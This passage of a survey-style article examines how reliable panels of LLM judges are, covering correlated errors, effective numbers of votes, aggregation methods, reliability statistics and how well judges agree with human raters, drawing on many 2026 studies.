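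When an auditor considers one item at a time, such as the proof, any remaining variation in the three verdicts may well be independent. But if the proof is misleading enough, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right about it, which violates Condorcet's other premise. Adding judges then makes a wrong majority more likely, just as drawing more samples from one model does on a question that the model usually gets wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the facts that must be held fixed to make votes independent include those that make some cases misleading.

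### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of dependence between two judges is the correlation between their errors, written φ (phi). With e₁ and e₂ as the two judges' error rates,

φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 when they are both wrong as often as independence predicts and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example with shared votes, both judges are wrong on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12% of items, compared with 4% under independence, so φ = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

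The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Write 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one, and let v be the variance of one judge's votes. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. For k votes with an average correlation of φ between pairs, the variance is

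(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Three judges with a φ of 0.5 are therefore worth 3 / 2 = 1.5 independent votes. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by k gives n_eff = 1 / (1/k + (1 − 1/k)φ). As k grows, 1/k shrinks towards zero and n_eff approaches 1/φ. With a φ of 0.5, even a very large panel is worth no more than two independent judges.

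Panels with the same effective number of votes can differ in how often their majority is right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a different model of dependence, in which each item has its own probability of being judged correctly and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell- or U-shaped. Under that model, the majority of three judges with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 is right 81.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% in the example above, although n_eff is 1.5 in both.

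Yang and colleagues tested their model on panels made of repeated samples from a single judge. On LLMBar, the correlation between samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, unlimited samples provide only as much evidence as 1.05 independent votes. Accuracy for the smallest Qwen3 judge rose only from 46.3% with one sample to 48.2% with five. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were typically wrong by 0.8 points. Panels drawn from different model families also did worse than predicted under the assumption of independence.

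### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025.

The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. People disagree about cases such as whether "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that a musician is performing for an audience. The ChaosNLI collection records 100 human labels for each item. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of its three datasets and counted the most common human label as correct. On the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judges instead chose which of two explanations better fitted a short story. Another 1,000 items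 came from RewardBench, the collection of labelled answer pairs.

Kohli simulated nine judges with the same patterns of mistakes as the real ones to predict how accurate the panel would be if its judges erred independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for differences in difficulty.

| | MNLI (main dataset) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
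|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ between judges | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority accuracy predicted under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset, n_eff for the nine judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, and it would approach 1 / 0.391 = 2.56 as more such judges were added. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four add only about a fifth of a vote.

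All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such failure would have been expected. On 29 of those 51 items, they gave the same wrong label. The panel was therefore unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than the others, of which 36.9% were wrong.

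Choosing models from different developers helped little. The two OpenAI models had a φ of 0.437 and the two Llama models 0.435, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective votes to 1.93. The experiment included only two same-developer pairs, so it provides little evidence about developers in general, but it does show that models from different developers are not necessarily independent.

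Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the number of effective votes. A chain-of-thought prompt raised average φ from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli argues that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning made a single model's wrong answers more alike. However, the judges may also have become less accurate individually, which could explain the panel's drop in accuracy without the increased correlation. Perhaps reasoning led them to a stricter logical reading than ordinary readers use.

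### How far to trust the figure of two votes

On many of these items, the "correct" label is a matter of opinion. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 of the main dataset's 1,000 items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on 22 fewer than half the people chose the most popular label. Half of these failures came from judges choosing "contradiction" where people had not. If the models define contradiction more broadly than the public does, every resulting disagreement counts as a shared error.

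Ambiguity does not explain the whole result. The panel of nine judges was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 clearer items, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed labels that do not depend on a crowd's majority.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three inference datasets, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is weaker, partly because Kohli draws ten labels for each item from the pooled human labels, treating annotators as interchangeable instead of tracking individuals across items. The human majority also defines the correct label, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct, while one that most models share can still count as an error.

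Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a larger panel of 32 models on the same three inference tasks and found a similar result, 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the count depends on whether the auditor wants the panel to identify the most common human label or to match how people's labels split. If people's labels for an item split 60%, 30% and 10%, a judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both wrong about the top label, but they miss the human split in different ways.

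Li, Yu and Li therefore asked how many randomly drawn human labels would reproduce the full human split as accurately as the 32 judges did. They found 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 for the three tasks, and estimate that adding judges of the same kind without limit would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. Varied errors do not guarantee an accurate average, so an auditor who reports an effective number of votes should say which measure produced it.

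### Shared errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of model errors. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

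When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, and two unrelated people would also often choose the same one. But some pairs of models agreed much more often than tempting options could explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

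More accurate models agreed more on their errors, and so, to a lesser extent, did models from the same company. According to the regression on the HELM data, when two models of average accuracy both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

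Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are often right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts that agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates expected agreement from the models' accuracy. If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and spread their errors evenly, by chance they would both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so expected agreement is 52%. If they agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.

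Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both question sets.

In the same study, nine judges also marked answers from 39 models without a reference solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will accept the wrong answer, so excluding a model from the panel that reviews its answers does not remove this bias.

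### Why better models may share more errors

Part of the trend can arise without any model copying another. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both get the same ten trick questions wrong, and each also misses 20 questions that the other gets right. The correlation between their errors is only 0.05. Both models then improve until each misses only the ten trick questions and two of its other 20. The correlation rises to 0.81, although the models still have only ten errors in common.

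In that example, the second model has become less useful as a reviewer because most of the errors it could catch are gone. Faulty answer keys have the same effect, since every model good enough to find the true answer will be marked wrong.

However, leftover hard questions do not seem to be the main explanation. When Goel and colleagues grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly, similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. Similarity rose more with difficulty among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

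Changing a model's architecture made less difference. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, but Goel and colleagues also examined Falcon3 Mamba, which does not. Before instruction training, its CAPA was 0.06 with a transformer from the same developer and 0.01 to 0.02 with transformers from two other companies. After instruction training, these figures rose to 0.11 and about 0.06. The comparison involves only a few small models, but it suggests that training data is a more likely source of shared errors than architecture.

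### Aggregation that allows for dependence

If some judges repeat one another, an auditor could try to give their votes less weight. The classic method for weighting voters without known answers does not do this. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 for combining the opinions of several observers. Applied to judges, it works as follows:

1. Start with the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
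2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The third step multiplies the evidence from each judge, which assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time, so each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 4. If three vote "incorrect" and two vote "correct", multiplying gives odds of 64 to 16, or 4 to 1, in favour of "incorrect". But if the three are copies of one model, they provide only one vote's worth of evidence, and the odds are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1, in favour of "correct".

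The second step can make the problem worse because judges that share errors agree with one another, which pulls the provisional answers towards their verdicts and makes them appear accurate. In Kohli's test, the Dawid–Skene method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on three datasets, with the largest gain, 1.4 points, on RewardBench, but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

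Kohli concludes that the correlated votes are the bottleneck and no weighting scheme can get round them. That is too strong as a general claim, because the pattern of agreement can itself carry information. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics that was originally about magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. With J_j as judge j's vote (0 or 1) and y as the true label,

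P(votes given y) ∝ exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k)

Here h_j describes how inclined judge j is to vote 1, and W_jk describes how strongly judges j and k tend to vote 1 together. If every W_jk is zero, the judges are independent. The values of h depend on the true label, and the values of W may too. If W is the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If W differs between labels, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree.

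Agreement between judges can reveal the true label even when no single vote does. As an extreme case, suppose every judge votes 1 half the time whatever the true label, but the judges tend to vote alike when the label is 1 and not when it is 0. The Dawid–Skene method cannot extract any information about the label from these votes. A rule that predicts 1 whenever the judges strongly agree, in either direction, becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

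On real data with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the method beat both kinds of vote by a wide margin.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, W depends on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

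Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the models to as many as 3,000 unlabelled items, which a small audit may not have. They also did not compare the panel with the best single judge, so their results show that modelling dependence can improve a panel, but not that the improved panel is better than its best member. The simple majority scored 56.1% on summaries, which is low given that about half the summaries were accurate, so some individual judges may have done considerably better.

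### A different kind of judge with the same errors

If similar training and reasoning produce shared errors, a judge that works differently should make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this idea in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared both with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on about 5,000 rubric judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

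Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident from each of the seven sets of texts rated mainly on graded scales. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The predicted share was 50.3%, based on how often the models gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's confident errors, the share was 86.5%, compared with a prediction of 47.9%. With more expensive models from the same companies, the shares were 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

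The human labels are again open to question. Among items rated by several people, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The people may have followed rating conventions that the models' rubrics did not state. If so, the models' shared "errors" were partly a reasonable reading of incomplete instructions.

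The two decision models may also be more similar to language models than they look. Perplexity built the Decider from a Qwen language model, and a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna may have labelled some of the Decider's training examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

The overlap limits how much combining judges can help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev gave the first verdict and passed uncertain items to one of the three language models. Even with the best possible cut-off for uncertainty, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, though often much cheaper. Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a statistically significant improvement over the best single judge.

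### What the panel is compared with

Studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether panels work often compare the panel with different alternatives. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on the main dataset, calculated from their error rates. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, which is 4.5 points higher than the average member's and 0.2 points higher than the best member's. On the other three datasets, the panel was less accurate than its best member.

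*SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct, found a similarly narrow margin. The best of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and used three times the computation. The panel that Verga and colleagues built looked stronger when compared with GPT-4, which was not one of its members. The small gains that SAGE found for panels were in consistency, not accuracy.

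If an auditor has no labelled items to identify the best judge, it is fairer to compare the panel with its average member, which the panel beat by several points in Kohli's main test. If the auditor has labels, using the best judge alone is usually cheaper than using the panel and about as accurate. Part of that judge's lead on a small sample may be luck, so its score should come from items that were not used to choose it.

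Labels can also help to build a better panel. A weaker judge can improve a panel more than a strong one that makes the same mistakes as the other members. Li, Yu and Li formed panels of the five or seven most accurate judges from their pool of 32 models. Replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the errors more varied. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

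Calculating φ also requires known answers, because the rate at which two judges agree does not show how often they are wrong together. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes stabilised after about 200 to 300 labelled items. If this number is close to one or two, the auditor should treat a unanimous panel much like a single judge and use the remaining budget for a different kind of check. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes this approach with factual claims. When the panel accepts a claim and the risk of a shared error is high, the system checks the claim against evidence instead of asking for more votes.

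## Whether agreement among models matches an outside standard

Agreement between judges is a form of reliability, which psychologists have studied for more than a century. According to classical test theory, their basic framework, a measure's reliability limits how closely it can match an outside standard.

### The limit that reliability sets

The theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a "true" score T and a random error E. T is the average score that a judge would give an item over endless repetitions. It includes any bias that stays the same every time, so a true score in this sense can be badly wrong. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

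reliability of X = var(T) / var(X)

If E is pure chance, it has no relation to the outside standard Y, and any correlation between X and Y must come from T. This gives

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √(reliability of X)

Since corr(T, Y) is at most 1, corr(X, Y) cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.95 allows any correlation up to 0.97, including 0. An auditor learns more from a reliability of 0.25, which rules out any correlation above 0.5.

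Labels contain random error as well. Allowing for both sources of error gives

corr(T_X, T_Y) = corr(X, Y) / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

This "correction for attenuation" estimates how closely the judge and the labels would match if neither varied by chance.

Both formulas assume that the judge's random errors are unrelated to the labels. This assumption fails if, for example, the experts saw the judge's verdicts before labelling. The measured correlation can then exceed the limit.

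### Reliability statistics that describe the test set

An auditor applying the limit has to choose a reliability statistic, and some of these depend more on the test set than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. The software could parse the judge's verdicts for 180 of the answers.

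The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to go together, so that an answer with one point is likely to have the others. With K as the number of points, p_j as the share of answers credited with point j, and s² as the variance of the total scores,

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

The KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels, so an auditor who used it as the judge's reliability would have given a perfect marker almost the same low rating.

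In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended little on the judge. When Zhu kept the error rate at the 4.72% measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a varied set of answers, slightly higher than the 0.451 for a judge with half that error rate on a less varied set.

Using KR-20 in the formula for the limit gives a wrong result. The limit comes out as 0.72, the square root of 0.522, yet the judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals. KR-20 treats the choice of these ten points, out of all those the checklist could have contained, as a source of random error. The correct totals depend on the same ten points, so they share this "error" and the assumption behind the limit does not hold.

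The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index compares how far the answers lie from the pass mark with how much their scores vary by chance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often the decision would match one based on a much larger set of checklist points. The table shows the results for a pass mark of five points out of ten.

| | Judge's verdicts | Error-free labels |
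|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the correct labels | 0.928 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The judge scored higher than a perfect marker on both statistics. Neither statistic uses the correct labels, so neither can measure how often the judge is right.

Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the correct labels, and reporting the judge's error rates. The judge in the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an auditor would know which points to rewrite first. The experiment used only one judge, and its artificial answers repeated the checklist's wording. Real answers would probably produce more errors.

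### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Putting the same item to a judge several times does measure the judge's own stability. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges by nine providers. They used three benchmarks with different kinds of label:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, with human preferences.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.
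- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is the accepted better one.

The judges ran at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues switched off or capped built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, so these judges might do better in normal use.

For 17 of the judges, they also repeated the MT-Bench and JudgeBench items three to five times and swapped the order of the answers. The table shows the three judges with the highest repeatability on JudgeBench, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

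| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts that changed with the order | Kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |

An auditor could not tell the third-worst of the 21 judges from the two best using the first column alone. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but its position bias there was 0.192, meaning that the first answer's share of wins was 19.2 percentage points away from the 50% expected when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

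The order swap was far more informative about a judge's kappa on JudgeBench than exact repetition was. Across the 17 judges, the rank correlation with kappa, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.9 for stability under swapping and about 0.4 for repeatability. Part of the correlation for swapping is built in, because when a judge changes its verdict after a swap, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

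The judges also ranked differently on MT-Bench, which tests whether they can predict which answer people will prefer, than on JudgeBench, which tests whether they can find the correct one. Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5 had almost equal kappas on MT-Bench (0.465 and 0.461) but scored 0.283 and 0.720 on JudgeBench. Llama fell from 5th place to 20th, and Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of the changes in rank could be due to chance, since all 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench and tiny differences decide the order. But the gap between Llama and Kimi on JudgeBench is much too large to be due to chance.

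Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure beside raw agreement.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat each item at least three times at temperature 0.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

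The third step is the weakest, because temperature 0 hides how uncertain a judge is. The fifth step would catch Qwen 3 8B but not a judge that always preferred the longer answer. Since ranks changed so much between benchmarks, a judge that passes all five steps may still do badly on the auditor's own items.

### How ties widen the gap between agreement and kappa

In the same paper, Norman and colleagues describe a "kappa deflation" that affected every judge. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (A, B or tie). They conclude that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

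The formula gives a different result:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

For an observed agreement p_o and a chance agreement p_e, the correction lowers the figure by

p_o − kappa = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

which is only 7.5 points here. Something else must account for most of the gap.

Ties probably explain the gap. The raw agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people labelled a tie. The paper's appendix does not specify whether kappa leaves them out too, but a chance rate of one third makes sense only if ties count. Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, reported GPT-4's agreement with people on the first turn of each conversation both with and without ties, and those figures reproduce the gap.

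| | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| With ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

The 85% in the first row is 36 points higher than the 0.49 in the second. Correcting for chance accounts for 15 of those points, and bringing back the ties accounts for the other 21. If Norman and colleagues' figures work the same way, the gap mainly reflects disagreement over which pairs are ties, and is not evidence that judges do little better than chance when people have a clear preference. An auditor can avoid this confusion by calculating agreement and kappa on the same items.

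### Judges and people on the same items

To check whether judges that agree with one another also agree with human labels, an auditor needs three figures for the same task: agreement among the judges, agreement among people, and agreement between the judges and people. Three studies from 2026 report all three.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each reply helped or refused. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) had five model judges and three people rate 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had three model judges and three senior law students rate GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court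 of Human Rights.

| What they judged | Statistic | Judges with judges | People with people | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with misconduct | Kappa | 0.942 | 0.878 | 0.857 and 0.868 |
| Answers in Indian languages: task quality | Correlation | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Answers in Indian languages: hallucinations | Correlation | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Answers in Indian languages: acceptable language | Correlation | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
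| Legal analyses: comprehensiveness | Alpha (last column: rank correlation) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

The statistics differ between studies, so the figures are best compared within a row.

#### Research misconduct

The two judges in *SciIntBench* gave the same verdict on 96.3% of 20,548 replies. Three people also labelled 1,000 of the replies, and each judge agreed with their consensus about as well as the people agreed with one another. This makes it unlikely that the judges agreed mainly because they shared a misunderstanding of what counts as helping. The judges agreed with each other slightly more than with the people, so they may share a few mistakes, but probably not many.

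Judges did similarly well in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which compared them with five experts on three properties of the models' submissions. Kappa between judges and experts ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts on each property. On a five-level scale for structure, the judge matched the experts' score exactly only 66.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.84 because the version used there gives partial credit for close scores.

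#### Answers in Indian languages

In a study by Mukherjee and colleagues, model judges agreed with one another on hallucinations and acceptable language about as well as people did. But their agreement with people was only 66% of the human level on hallucinations and 58% on acceptable language. It was 88% on task quality, which depends on requirements a rater can verify.

The correction for attenuation shows whether random variation could explain these gaps. For acceptable language, it gives

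0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. Even without random error, the judges' shared view of acceptable language would differ considerably from the people's. Adding more judges of the same kind would not remove this difference, because it is between the groups as a whole. The contrast with task quality is suggestive, but it is based on one verifiable criterion.

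Comparing judges with an average of human ratings can hide the gap between judges and people. An average of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with the average of the three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between pairs of people, but it does not show that the judges outperformed them, because the 0.474 comes from comparing single ratings. A fair test compares a judge and a person with the same reference, and there the judges remained behind the people on average.

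The judges agreed with one another more than with people, and this gap was wider on health advice in three of the languages. When choosing the better of two answers, the judges had a kappa of 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. Training three open-weight judges on human ratings made them use more of the scoring scale, but raised their average correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13.

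#### Human rights cases

In the court study, the model judges agreed with one another far more than the law students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average ratings. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. This conclusion is hard to establish because the students' ratings had low reliability.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings from r, the reliability of one:

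reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an r of 0.09 and three students, the result is 0.23, and its square root is 0.48. Even a judge that perfectly captured the students' shared opinion would therefore be expected to correlate at only about 0.48 with their average. GPT-5.5, the judge closest to the students, reached 0.33. The calculation is rough because alpha only approximates r, but it suggests that noise in the standard explains much of the poor match.

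The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were 4s and 5s, which left little variation for alpha or a correlation to measure. The judges and the students agreed on which of three prompts produced the best analyses. The study therefore gives more support for using these judges to compare prompts than for trusting their score for a single analysis.

The court later ruled on these cases. GPT-5.4 predicted the ruling correctly 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. The students' ratings of an analysis had a correlation of just 0.08 with whether its prediction was correct. A judge model's agreement with experts about the reasoning would therefore need to be tested separately from its ability to identify correct predictions. With only 22 cases, the study could have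 missed a moderate correlation.

#### Rankings of legal exam answers

Judges agree more easily on rankings than on individual verdicts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on magistrate-level legal tasks with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. *Magis-Bench* interprets this as a sign that the judges were responding to "genuine quality differences", but judges with the same biases would also produce matching rankings. W also tends to be high when the models being ranked differ widely.

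### Experts and crowdworkers with different standards

An outside standard can also be reliable and still be the wrong one. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

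Across the four criteria, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. The same scores would therefore look useful or worthless to an auditor depending on which group's ratings the auditor used for comparison.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another more than they would have by answering at random. The correlation between one crowdworker's ratings and the average of the others' was about 0.62. Their average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83, which by the square-root rule would allow another measure to correlate with it at up to 0.91. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

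The summaries came from 16 programs, each of which had summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan could check whether each group's ratings depended on the program or the article. The program explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article and would be useless for comparing summarising programs.

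A stronger judge did not solve the problem. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. An auditor with only the crowdworkers' labels might have concluded that the larger model was no better.

The experts' ratings are also open to question. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, which would have raised their agreement. The two groups therefore differed in procedure as well as expertise, and Narayanan does not claim to know which difference mattered.

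*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the same two groups with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Both judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, their agreement with the experts was negative, although Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on that criterion. The difference may be due to the choice of statistic, because Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 gave much lower fluency scores than the experts, and a gap like that lowers alpha but not a correlation. An auditor can use a harsh judge to rank summaries but not to apply a pass mark.

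### Clinicians and incomplete questions

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models are cautious when a health conversation is incomplete, a behaviour that has no answer key. Software deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered what was left. A safe answer would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it. The same four models then judged all 200 answers, including their own.

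The judges agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.65). Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, then labelled 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. Each judge agreed less well with the majority label from these three physicians (kappa 0.20 to 0.43).

The judges erred toward leniency, accepting between 66% and 84% of the answers as suitably cautious, compared with 54% for the human majority. In a medical audit, leniency is more dangerous than excessive strictness because it makes overconfident models look safe.

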